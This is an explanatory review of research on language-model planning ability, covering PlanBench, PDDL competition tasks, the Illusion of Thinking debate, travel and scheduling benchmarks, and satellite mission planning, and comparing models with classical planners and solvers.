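A model can learn to track which conditions hold during a long plan if every effect of every action changes something. Suppose a bag can receive a red ball only when it has none, and lose one only when it has one. To know whether the bag holds a red ball, the model only needs to count additions and removals, and attention is good at counting. The model can also learn to track conditions if actions only make them true, never false.

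If adding a red ball to a bag that already has one is allowed and does nothing, the model can no longer work out what is in the bag by counting actions. It must find the last action that affected the bag, and the researchers prove that for some such domains transformers should not be expected to generalise to longer plans. Domains in which an action's effect depends on the current state can be harder still. For example, if pressing a switch turns a light on when it is off and off when it is on, the model must know whether the number of presses is odd or even.

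Experiments with small transformers matched the theory. The models trained on plans of 11 to 100 actions and were tested on checking plans of 101 to 200. They stayed accurate where every effect changed something, got worse on the bag puzzle with redundant actions, and did no better than chance on a game of switches. When the researchers rewrote that game with a separate action for each combination of lights, the models checked longer plans perfectly. According to Sarrof and colleagues, 70% of the domains in a 2023 competition track have generators that produce only problems of the easy type.

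Driving and loading at the depot belong to the easy type, because a van that leaves B is always at B beforehand. Traffic reports don't belong to it, because each new report replaces the previous one. If a log reads "open, open, closed, open", only the last entry shows whether the road is open, and counting the entries of each kind doesn't help.

However, the models in these experiments gave a verdict straight after reading the plan. A reasoning model might avoid the difficulty by writing out the state after each action and then checking only the next action. This could work only if the model uses what it writes.

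### What the intermediate text is

That question is in dispute. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop treating intermediate text as a record of reasoning. This goes further than Kambhampati's 2025 warning, and much of the evidence comes from planning.

The group trained transformers to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a log of a standard search algorithm's steps in solving it, and the path. As in the group's 2025 paper, an invalid log could still end in a correct answer. The group then trained other models on examples in which each maze was paired with the log from an unrelated maze. Accuracy was high when all the logs were correct and when all were swapped, and dipped only when the training data mixed the two. *Beyond Semantics*, an account of this work, adds that models trained on corrupted logs did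 better on unfamiliar mazes, and that further reinforcement learning improved the answers without making the logs more valid.

The length of the text was no better a guide. A model trained on complicated mazes failed on empty ones, where the path is obvious, and often wrote extremely long logs for them. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that intermediate text may work like an addition to the prompt that makes a good answer more likely, even if it means nothing to a reader. They also report an experiment in which showing people the text made them more likely to accept wrong answers.

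Their claim excludes tool calls and their results, which have a meaning outside the model. This matters for interactive planning, where "Drive van 1 to E" is an order regardless of the purpose of the text before it.

The best reply, made in *State over Tokens* (2025), is that intermediate text is an important part of the process that produces the answer, even though it is not a faithful account of that process. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) supports this with experiments. Replacing intermediate values in the text with random ones affected the final output, but removing the words around the values did no harm. On this view, the values serve as memory that the model writes to and reads from later.

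The two sets of results are compatible. A small transformer trained on one kind of maze may learn to find the path without using its log, while a model doing a calculation too long to finish at once may have to store partial results in its text. The maze experiments show that good answers don't require valid text, but not that a frontier model ignores its own arithmetic. The number of steps in a model's text can't simply be used as n in the formula, because some steps may not affect the answer.

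The dispatcher therefore has to check the route itself, however sensible the reasoning looks. A researcher could also use the depot example to test whether a model relies on its written reasoning. If the model has written that van 1 reaches E at minute 30, the researcher could change this to minute 40 and let the model continue. A model that relies on the number will put the van at the clinic at minute 55, five minutes too late, and reject the route. If it still sends the van through E, it either ignored the number or worked out the time again.

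## Planning problems with every rule stated in advance

Researchers can't work out a model's error rate from theory, so they have to measure it. The cleanest way to do this is with classical planning problems. Researchers give the model every rule, the starting state and the goal, and the model writes a complete plan. A program then runs the plan to check that each step is legal and that the final state meets the goal.

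### PlanBench and the disguised blocks

The longest-running test of this kind, *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), began as a check on claims about GPT-3. It puts problems from planning competitions into plain English and centres on 600 small Blocksworld problems. The prompt lists four actions (pick up, put down, stack, unstack) and the conditions for each, such as holding only one block at a time. It then gives one solved problem and a new one to solve.

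In one of these problems, the red block is on the blue block, the yellow block is on the orange block, and the goal is to put the orange block on the red one. The shortest plan has four actions. GPT-4's plan had six because it unnecessarily took the red block off the blue one, but it still passed, since any valid plan counts. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the 600 problems, and InstructGPT-3, an older model, solved 6.8%.

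A model might solve such problems by remembering texts about stacking blocks, so PlanBench also has a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld. It keeps the same rules but uses misleading names, such as "attack" for "pick up" and "feast" for "unstack". A classical planner ignores names and behaves identically on both versions, but language models did much worse on the disguised one. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports a September 2024 retest in which the best ordinary model solved 62.6% of the plain problems and none reached 5% on the disguised ones.

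The release of OpenAI's o1-preview about a week earlier prompted the retest. The model solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, it solved 37.3%, while earlier models had scored zero. All of these problems had three to five blocks and needed at most 16 steps. On 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview solved 23.6%, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28 steps.

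It was also expensive, at about $42 per hundred problems against $1.80 for GPT-4, and took 40 seconds per problem on average. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. The journal version, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities of the Reasoning Model O1* (2025), adds a case study in which other ways of spending the same money on computation did just as well.

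By 2026 the small problems no longer challenged the best models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on four PlanBench sets, and Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of each without help. But GPT-5.4 solved only 33% of Mystery Blocksworld and averaged 28% over the four sets. The smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77%, so GPT-5.4's low score was probably not due to poor planning. GPT-5.4 may have reasoned very little by default. The grading may also have affected its score, because a language model compared each plan with a reference solution instead of running it.

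### 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues set a much harder test, first posted in November 2025 and extended to newer models in 2026. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, so the models were unlikely to have seen them. The prompt contains the PDDL files, a checklist of common mistakes, and two solved examples from other domains. Each model gets one attempt per task and no tools. VAL, a standard plan checker, checks each answer, and valid plans of any length count.

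The comparison is with three classical planners, LAMA and the newer DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. LAMA ran only the first stage of its search, on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and a limit of 30 minutes per task. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved, first with the normal names and then with every name replaced by a random string.

| System | Normal names | Scrambled names |
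|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all three planners when the names were normal, and solved three fewer tasks than the best planner when the names were scrambled. With one attempt per task, that gap is too small to show a real difference. In about a year, unaided reasoning models went from well behind a good classical planner to level with it or ahead.

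When a planner can't solve a task, it runs out of time or memory and returns nothing, whereas a model usually returns a plan that doesn't work, with no sign that it is wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 tasks unsolved, so anyone using it for planning would need to check its plans with a validator such as VAL.

A model can still recognize a planning domain after its names are scrambled. Renamed Blocksworld still has four actions, one of which requires the equivalent of a free hand and an uncovered block. A model that notices this pattern can translate the problem back and use what it knows about blocks. This wasn't enough for older models. When Valmeekam and colleagues put the translation in the prompt, GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the disguised problems.

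Reasoning models seem to do much of this translation in their intermediate text. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), the open model QwQ-32B typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to solve a disguised Blocksworld problem, far more than for a plain one. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote much more on the scrambled tasks of Corrêa and colleagues, and it solved 28 scrambled Blocksworld tasks against 21 unscrambled ones. The extra reasoning may have helped, though some of that gap could be chance. A high score on scrambled tasks therefore doesn't show whether the model worked from the formal rules alone, as it would have to on a really new problem, or recognised an old problem behind them.

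### Where the models lead and where they lag

GPT-5 and LAMA have almost the same total, but they got there by solving different tasks.

| Domain | What the plan must do | Largest task | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | collect spanners, tighten nuts at a gate | 474 spanners | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Childsnack | make and serve sandwiches, respecting allergies | 284 children | 18 | 38 | 33 |
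| Floortile | have robots paint a pattern on a floor | 899 tiles | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Transport | deliver packages by road | 49 vehicles | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| Sokoban | push boxes onto marked squares | 78 boxes | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Blocksworld | restack blocks | 477 blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Miconic | carry passengers by lift | 470 passengers | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | take samples and pictures, send data | 29 rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 |

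In Spanner, the path to the gate runs one way and each spanner tightens only one nut, so a worker who arrives with too few spanners cannot finish. LAMA probably did badly because the estimates that guide its search largely ignore what actions use up. It is easy to see from the rules that the worker should pick up every spanner on the way. Doing so solves every task, and GPT-5 solved all 45.

GPT-5 did worse than LAMA in Miconic, Rovers and Sokoban, probably for a different reason in each. Miconic also has an easy rule, but the plans are long. LAMA's longest has 1,438 steps, and a single mistake in copying out the trips makes the plan invalid. In Rovers, each vehicle has its own equipment and its own passable routes, so nearly every step depends on looking up several facts in a long file. Sokoban requires search, because the player can push boxes but not pull them, and one careless push can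 leave a box permanently stuck.

Transport is the domain closest to the depot, and GPT-5 solved 27 of the 45 Transport tasks. But Transport has no deadline like the clinic's closing at minute 50, and a plan that delivers the packages one at a time is as good as any other.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked whether the plans were also as short as possible. They gave Gemini 3 Pro large Blocksworld problems in which no stack holds more than one of the blocks that the goal mentions. The shortest plan then has a simple length,

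C = Σ 2d + 2(g − 1)

where g is the number of goal blocks and d is the number of blocks on top of each one. If three goal blocks lie under two, zero and four others, uncovering them takes 12 actions and stacking them takes 4, for a total of 16. Gemini 3 Pro produced plans of exactly this length with more than 100 goal blocks. LAMA began to fail or to write needlessly long plans at about 25.

Optimal Blocksworld is hard because of the deadlocks that Gupta and Nau described, but these can't form when the goal blocks are in separate stacks, as they are in these problems. When the researchers put two goal blocks in each stack, the model still solved about 58% of the problems, but its plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model has an efficient strategy for the simple case and uses a cruder one otherwise. Their figures for the simple case are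 not quite consistent, because they describe every successful plan as optimal but also report that the model solved 58% of those problems and only 21% optimally.

The comparison with planners also depends on the time allowed. An optimal planner solved none of these problems, but it had only 60 seconds for each. Planners need much less computing hardware. LAMA needed one processor core, whereas Corrêa and colleagues estimate that running DeepSeek R1 takes more than 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors. GPT-5's part of the experiment cost about $100, or roughly 14 cents a task if that covers both versions. GPT-5 answered every task within 30 minutes and Gemini 2.5 Pro within 10. A dispatcher could afford 14 cents but might not be able to wait that long, since van 1 has five minutes to spare.

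### The Illusion of Thinking and its critics

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Thinking*, half a year before the first of these results. They tested models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step, and used a simulator to check every move. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The others were a checker-jumping puzzle, a river crossing with jealous bodyguards, and Blocksworld.

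The main comparison was between matched pairs of models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but beyond some size both scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks, which need 127 and 255 moves. Near the size where their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well under the token limit. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help.

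Lawsen (2025) replied within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the experiments measured something else. Some of the objections are much stronger than others.

The soundest criticism concerns the river crossing. With six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the Apple group had marked the models as failing it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication, also criticises these impossible cases. The Apple group removed them from a revised version, but points out that the models mostly failed even with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

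Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room to write, but output limits can't be the main cause of the collapse. A Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and the collapse came at about eight disks, which need only about 2,550. Lawsen grants that the models failed well before the limit, and suggests that they chose to stop. In one replication a model did write that it would break off to avoid making the answer too long. Yet Shojaee and colleagues found the first illegal move at around move 40 of 255, which is a mistake, not a decision to stop. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a retest with a 30,000-token budget in which no answer hit the limit.

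The Blocksworld prompt asked for the shortest sequence of moves, but the checker accepted any valid one. A model that followed the prompt was trying to solve the NP-hard version of the problem. This complaint is fair, but it doesn't apply to the other three puzzles.

Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of moves. Nearly all the answers were right, though the sample was small. The Apple group replied that they wanted to test reasoning, and that programs for such puzzles are probably in the training data. The recursive program is in many textbooks, so writing it is weak evidence of planning ability, but it does show that the models knew the method. If they knew the method, and being told it again didn't help, then they failed at carrying it out over hundreds of moves.

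*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this reading with a variant of the test. The prompt gives a rule for finding which disk to move: write the move number in binary and find the last 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so disk 3 moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the list of moves grew, as expected if small random errors build up. This can happen even when a model is equally good at every move. With 99.7% accuracy per move, for example, it completes five disks 91% of the time, eight disks 46% of the time and ten disks 5% of the time.

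A constant error rate per move doesn't fully explain the Apple data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. A constant error rate would not depend on the number of disks, so the model may have approached the larger puzzle differently. The errors also don't come only from randomness in how models choose words. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek R1 always pick its most likely next token, it still collapsed at eight disks.

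The plan length at which models fail depends on the model. The early 2025 models that the Apple group tested failed at 100 to 200 moves, while GPT-5, released in August 2025, wrote a valid lift plan of 1,729 steps.

### Corridors and sliding tiles

Two later studies found that models had trouble with problems that look far easier. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced Sokoban to a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The player only has to walk in one direction until the box is on the goal. The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long, in four orientations, and DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and the open model gpt-oss-120b tried each map eight times. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the shortest solution exactly.

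Accuracy was good for short corridors, fell fast beyond 25 to 30 moves, and was close to zero for the longest. *The Deterministic Horizon* claims a similar limit of 19 to 31 steps. Unlike the Apple group, Monti and colleagues saw no drop in effort as the problems grew. The models wrote more for longer corridors, and on the longest ones they often repeated the same move or thought until they hit the cap of 32,768 tokens.

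*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested four models without tools on 50 random boards of the 8-puzzle. The player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid with one gap until the numbers are in order. No board needs more than 31 moves. GPT-5 with extended reasoning did best, solving 30% of the boards when the prompt included three worked examples of a search procedure. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most one board.

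The researchers then let the models continue from the last valid board, with up to three more attempts. GPT-5 reached 68% when it was given a description of the previous mistake and, as a hint, the length of the shortest solution. It averaged 24 minutes, 75,000 tokens and 49 moves per solved puzzle, when 21 moves would have been enough. The 8-puzzle has only 181,440 solvable boards, and a simple program can search all of them in seconds.

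### Why the scores disagree

The choice of models explains part of the contrast. DeepSeek R1 solved 157 of the 360 competition tasks, GPT-5 solved 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The Apple puzzle and corridor tests used R1 and models of its generation, or small models. But the model's age can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 matched LAMA on the competition tasks and still solved fewer than a third of the 8-puzzles on the first attempt.

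Performance also depends on whether a simple rule solves the problem. Collecting every spanner is such a rule, as is the table-first recipe for Blocksworld, and a model has to find each only once. No such rule solves the 8-puzzle in the few dozen moves that GPT-5 typically used. A slide that moves one tile towards its place may block another, so the solver has to look ahead to choose its moves.

All these tests require the whole plan in one pass, so the model has to keep track of the state by itself. Writing out the state of an 8-puzzle takes only nine numbers per move. For 477 blocks and a plan of 1,194 steps, the longest that LAMA found, it would take more than half a million entries in total. A model can manage such a task only if its method needs little of the state at any moment, as the table-first recipe does. The corridor study allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens and the 8-puzzle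 study 64,000, while Corrêa and colleagues set no limit beyond the provider's own.

The corridors are also hard for a model to read. The map is a grid of characters, mostly # signs that stand for walls. A model reads text in tokens, which can each cover several characters, so it doesn't directly see how long the corridor is. If it miscounts by one, its answer is wrong even though its plan (keep walking) is right. Monti and colleagues think miscounting is the main source of error, and their follow-up supports this. They had GPT-5-mini describe the corridor in PDDL and pass it to a planner. Only 7 of 320 runs failed on syntax, but accuracy improved modestly because the model often described a corridor of the wrong length. It did worst on vertical corridors, where each square is on its own line.

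A PDDL file for Sokoban names every square and lists its neighbours, so a model doesn't need to count squares. DeepSeek R1 solved 10 of the 45 competition Sokoban tasks in that form, although it couldn't reliably push one box down a long corridor drawn in characters. Corridor scores are therefore a poor measure of planning ability, but they matter to anyone who wants to give a model a map, timetable or floor plan as plain text.

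### Nothing hidden and nothing moving

In all of these problems, the state changes only when the planner acts, and the prompt describes it completely. PlanBench comes closest to the road closure in its replanning test. A program runs the first part of a plan, then puts the block in the hand onto another block at random. The model then receives a description of the change and has to write a new plan. GPT-4 solved 48.1% of these cases, compared with 34.3% when planning from the start. But the description is complete and correct, and nothing else changes while the model thinks. The dispatcher at minute 20, by contrast, knows that the road from B to C is closed but not whether the road from B to E is open.

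A planner should be able to recognise when a problem has no solution. In 2024 Valmeekam and colleagues changed 100 Blocksworld problems so that no plan could reach the goal. The model o1-preview recognised 27 of them as impossible and wrote a complete but useless plan for 54. Among problems with random names, it also declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Both kinds of mistake would matter at the depot. Once van 1 is back at A, no route reaches the clinic in time, and the dispatcher should phone the receptionist. If the model gives up while van 1 is at B, the clinic loses a parcel that could have arrived at minute 45.

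Schepanowski and Ling ran the only experiment here in which models acted step by step. A program showed the model the current board, a list of the legal moves and the previous move, asked for one move, carried it out and asked again, up to 50 times. None of the four models solved any puzzles. GPT-5 returned to an earlier board in every run, which ended the run. GPT-5-mini made about 47 legal moves per puzzle but got only about six steps closer to the goal.

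GPT-5 had solved 30% of the same boards when it planned in advance. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues proved that interaction alone doesn't make a fully described task harder, so the drop to zero must come from how the model acted and what information the harness saved for it. The prompt didn't list the boards already visited or include notes on any plan, so GPT-5 had to plan from scratch at every move. It might have done much better with a harness that saved its notes.

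Even in this experiment, the feedback gave the model no new information, because the model could have worked out each new board from the previous board and the move. A planner could not work out the contents of a driver's message about traffic in this way.

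## Travel plans, timetables and mission schedules

Few people who need a plan can list the possible actions with their preconditions and effects. A traveller might ask for a two-day trip to Nanjing for three friends, with a birthday dinner, and the planner has to find out which trains have seats and when the museum opens. Several tests now state planning problems this way, in ordinary language and with some constraints unstated. In many of them the model can look things up, so it gets new information from feedback, unlike in the sliding-tile puzzles.

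### Scoring a travel plan

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, includes a travel test in which a model must write a minute-by-minute itinerary with costs. A program checks the itinerary on 21 points in eight areas, including opening hours, travel times, variety and budget arithmetic. The commonsense score is the share of areas in which the plan passes every check. The personalised score is 1 if the plan meets all the traveller's stated wishes and 0 otherwise. The composite score is the average of the two, and whole-plan accuracy counts only plans with full marks on both.

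Here is how four versions of a Nanjing plan would score.

| Plan | Commonsense | Personalised | Composite | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Museum is closed that day | 0.875 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Museum is closed and the budget total is wrong | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Hotel lacks the washing machine the traveller asked for | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Small error rates compound over many checks, as they do over many steps. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, averaged 88.5% on commonsense and 83.3% on personal wishes. If its failures were independent and spread evenly over the eight commonsense areas, about 31% of its plans would be flawless (0.885⁸ × 0.833). The actual figure was 35.0%.

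Errors don't have to be independent, though. On the March 2026 leaderboard of Qwen's *DeepPlanning*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.1% and 80.3% on the two parts, slightly lower than GPT-5.2 on both. The same calculation predicts that 24% of its plans would be flawless, but 61.5% were, because its mistakes were concentrated in fewer plans. The scores imply that a failed GPT-5.2 plan missed 1.4 of the eight areas on average, and a failed Opus 4.6 plan missed 2.9. Someone who corrects plans by hand might prefer GPT-5.2's near misses, while someone who books plans without checking them should prefer Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2 leads by 85.8 to 83.2 on the composite score, which doesn't reflect this difference.

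### From TravelPlanner to DeepPlanning

The best-known early test of this type, *TravelPlanner* (2024), has 1,225 travel requests in nine groups, sorted by trip length and number of hard constraints. The model either gathers information with tools and then writes the plan (two-stage mode) or gets the information in the prompt (sole-planning mode). GPT-4 got 0.6% of the plans right when the test came out. Later, *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning* (2024) reported 15.6% for OpenAI's o1, with the information supplied.

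Natural Plan, also from 2024, covers trips, meetings and calendars. Researchers now use it and TravelPlanner mainly for comparison with newer tests. Zhang and colleagues object that TravelPlanner's plans are laid out by the day rather than the minute, which makes its overall constraints too coarse. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *SCHEDBench*, point out that Natural Plan checks whether a plan is valid but not how good it is.

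DeepPlanning has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks in English. The model works in a closed environment with nine tools for travel tasks or fifteen for shopping tasks, and it can make up to 400 tool calls per task. A travel task has about 7,700 database records on average, taken from real data on trains, flights, hotels, restaurants and sights in Chinese cities.

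The researchers built each task backwards from a solution. They chose a route or a set of products, added personal preferences, and then added obstacles that the model can discover only by using its tools, such as an attraction that is closed on the planned day or a flight with two seats left for four people. They adjusted the data until exactly one best answer remained. A language model then wrote the request in conversational language, and people checked it.

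Coupons make shopping tasks difficult. Suppose a coupon takes 60 yuan off orders of 300 or more. A cart that costs 290 gets no discount, but swapping in a shirt that costs 20 more raises the total to 310, which the coupon reduces to 250. The cheapest cart can therefore contain items that are not the cheapest, and a model that picks each item separately will miss it. A cart counts as correct only if every product matches the reference.

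The table gives some of the March results, in percent and averaged over four runs.

| Model | Travel, composite | Travel, whole plan | Shopping, whole cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.2 | 61.5 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 85.8 | 35.0 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 42.1 | 0.4 | 13.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus, with reasoning | 76.2 | 25.0 | 46.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus, without | 81.6 | 26.3 | 48.9 |
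| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 75.1 | 22.7 | 51.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, without | 63.1 | 6.7 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4 | 5.9 | 61.6 |

The best model in January wrote flawless travel plans 35% of the time, and the best in March did so 61.5% of the time. The March list predates the strongest models of late 2026, so it probably understates what models can now do. The shopping scores are less stable than the travel scores because Qwen changed some shopping tasks and corrected reference answers in March. GPT-5.2's shopping score then rose from 54.2% to 61.4% without any change to the model.

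### More reasoning, more looking up

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models with explicit reasoning consistently beat those without it. This holds for most pairs of settings, and the gap is very large for GPT-5.2, which scores 0.4% without reasoning. But Qwen-3.5-Plus, which the researchers added in March, did slightly better without reasoning on every measure in the table. Extended reasoning therefore isn't always necessary, and GPT-5.2's low score doesn't show what other models can do when they answer directly.

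With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.5 had fewer exchanges with the environment on travel tasks (12.5 instead of 16.9) and made slightly fewer tool calls (72.9 instead of 79.5). Across models, though, those that made more tool calls generally scored higher. GPT-5.2 made about 224 calls per travel task, many of them to confirm times, transfers and prices.

Models can also send several tool calls at once. GPT-5.1 bundled its calls, whereas GPT-5.2 mostly worked step by step, scoring 12.7% higher but taking nearly ten times as many turns. The higher score justifies the extra turns when planning a holiday for next month, but a dispatcher with a van waiting at a closed road should ask the road authority and the clinic at the same time.

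The researchers examined 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning, 80 in travel and 60 in shopping. A run could contain several errors. The most common were failures to fit the parts of a plan together, with 101 in travel and 52 in shopping. These included overlapping times, a repeated type of restaurant and a missed combination of coupons. The second most common error was missing an unstated constraint, like the two remaining seats, with 86 cases in travel and 21 in shopping. The model also skipped look-ups, especially when a trip had many sights, and sometimes misreported facts it had found, for example by turning a price of 100 yuan into 150.

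Composite scores fell as trips grew from two days to seven, which is consistent with errors accumulating. The tasks are synthetic, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real requests may differ. Real travellers can also answer questions, so a model that could ask whether the friends mind an early train might avoid some of these mistakes.

### Feasible is not the same as good

The travel scores count violated constraints and mostly do not reflect whether a better itinerary existed. For a firm that schedules vans or machines, the difference between an acceptable plan and a good one can account for all of its profit.

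*REALM-Bench* (Geng and Chang, 2025) includes a ride-sharing problem in which four passengers need to reach Boston's airport by set times, and three cars with two seats each are available. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 both sent all three cars. Everyone arrived on time, but the cars drove 123 km in total. Two cars could have done it in 87 km, because a driver who picks up two passengers 10 km apart saves an entire trip to the airport.

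In some problems, a feasible plan is so easy to find that finding one is little evidence of planning ability. Suppose ten orders each need an hour of cutting and then an hour of painting, with one cutter and one paint line. Finishing each order before starting the next breaks no rule but takes 20 hours. Cutting each order while the previous one is being painted takes only 11. Problems like this, where each job must visit machines in a fixed order, are called job shops.

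Sharma and Sharma put 1,132 scheduling problems from standard collections into plain English, including job shops, projects, nurse rosters and university timetables. Models had to answer without tools and give only the final schedule. GPT-5.5 produced a feasible schedule for 55.9% of the problems, and the next best model, Gemini 3 Flash, for 29.5%. GPT-5.5's results varied widely by problem type. It produced feasible schedules for all 80 hard job shops, 4% of the hard single-mode projects (where activities share limited resources) and one of the 21 timetables. A job shop can always be scheduled feasibly by completing one order at a time, so the perfect score there doesn't show that the schedules were good.

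Claude Opus 4.6, which leads DeepPlanning, found feasible solutions to only 8.9% of these problems, and GPT-5.4 to 3.7%. Sharma and Sharma ran most models at their default settings, so some may have reasoned very little before answering. More worryingly, models broke different numbers of rules when the same problem's constraints were listed in a different order, and the change was larger than the researchers' measure of random variation. Reordering the constraints would not make a classical scheduling program perform worse.

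### Business files and solver baselines

In practice, people who make schedules can use a computer. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 107 planning tasks from areas such as transport, manufacturing and health care. Each task came as a written brief with several data files. The agent had 45 minutes to write a program, which could use open-source optimisation software and had five minutes to produce a plan.

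To pass, a plan must break no hard rule and come close to a reference plan. For most tasks the quality score is

q = ½ × (1 + g/W), limited to between 0 and 1

where g is the improvement over the reference and W is the distance from the reference to the best value that is mathematically possible. A plan passes if q is above 0.4. If the reference routes cost 1,000 and no routes can cost less than 950, W is 50 and a plan must cost less than 1,010. In this example a feasible plan that costs 2% too much fails.

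GPT-5.4 did best, passing 35.5% of tasks. It produced feasible plans for about 57%, so more than a third of its feasible plans were not good enough to pass. It passed 20.6% of hard tasks. Transport was among the hardest areas. Li and colleagues traced 54.8% of the failures to how agents set up the problem, for example by missing a business rule or building a model too large to solve, so a better solver alone would not have helped with those. Longer and more expensive runs did not reliably pass more often.

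Five months later, agents did far better on problems that needed no such investigation. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write their own schedulers using only open-source tools. One problem had 100 jobs, 1,000 machines and 100,000 operations. No schedule for it can be shorter than 522,298 time units, and the best previously known schedule took 533,080. A solver written by the agent found one that took 525,515, 0.6% above the lower bound.

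The unchanged program improved the best known schedules for all ten problems in its family and found provably optimal schedules for two of them. With equal time on the same workstation, its schedules were 0.0–1.8% above the lower bounds, compared with 2.6–5.8% for IBM's CP Optimizer and 2.4–4.4% for Hexaly, another commercial solver. CP Optimizer remained ahead on one set of problems with transport robots, in which machining takes much longer than driving. In some runs, people helped with goals, papers and computing resources but wrote no solver code.

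Albrecht and colleagues used newer models than Li and colleagues and allowed up to five hours for an autonomous run, so we can't tell from the two studies what caused the difference in results. The type of task probably contributed. Job-shop problems share some advantages with mathematics and programming, such as a full problem statement, exact checks and easy retries. In ORAgentBench, the agent first had to work out the problem from documents, and a hidden checker judged the result.

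A hospital comparison is closer to everyday use but harder to interpret. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Radiotherapy Patient Scheduling* (2026) had a language model schedule 260 simulated days of radiotherapy and compared it with optimisation software on the same cases. With one version of its instructions, the model kept about 99% of treatment sessions inside a preferred 60-minute weekly window, with limited overtime. The study does not claim that the model is better than the software or ready for clinical use. The software optimised the weighted mix of goals it was given, so part of the difference between the two may come from the weights.

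### Satellites and antennas

Space mission schedules must also satisfy physical constraints. A satellite must have enough power and storage, needs time to turn from one target to the next, and can reach a ground station only while passing over it. *AstroReason-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five kinds of mission planning, with five cases of each. The models worked in a coding harness with simulator tools, could write their own scripts, and had two hours per case.

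In one task the planner divides antenna time on NASA's Deep Space Network, which communicates with distant spacecraft, among missions that together request more than is available. The score is calculated by taking the fraction of requested time that each mission doesn't get, squaring these fractions, averaging them and taking the square root. Lower is better, and the squaring penalizes unfair schedules. For two missions, the score is 0.5 if each gets half of its requested time and 0.71 if one gets everything and the other nothing.

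| Task | Measure | Best conventional method | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna time | unmet share, lower is better | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Revisiting targets | average hours between looks, lower is better | 13.65 | 18.83 |
| Covering a region | share of the area photographed | 3% | 11% |
| Stereo images | share of targets with a valid pair | 0% | 18% |
| Linking distant stations | share of time with a connection | 0% | 7% |

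Simple dispatch rules scored 0.87–0.89 on antenna time, so the agents did much better than the rules but much worse than the specialised solver. Every agent also left at least one mission with no antenna time. Wang and colleagues concluded that agents lack systematic search but cope better with unusual structure, such as the need to take two matching photographs from different angles.

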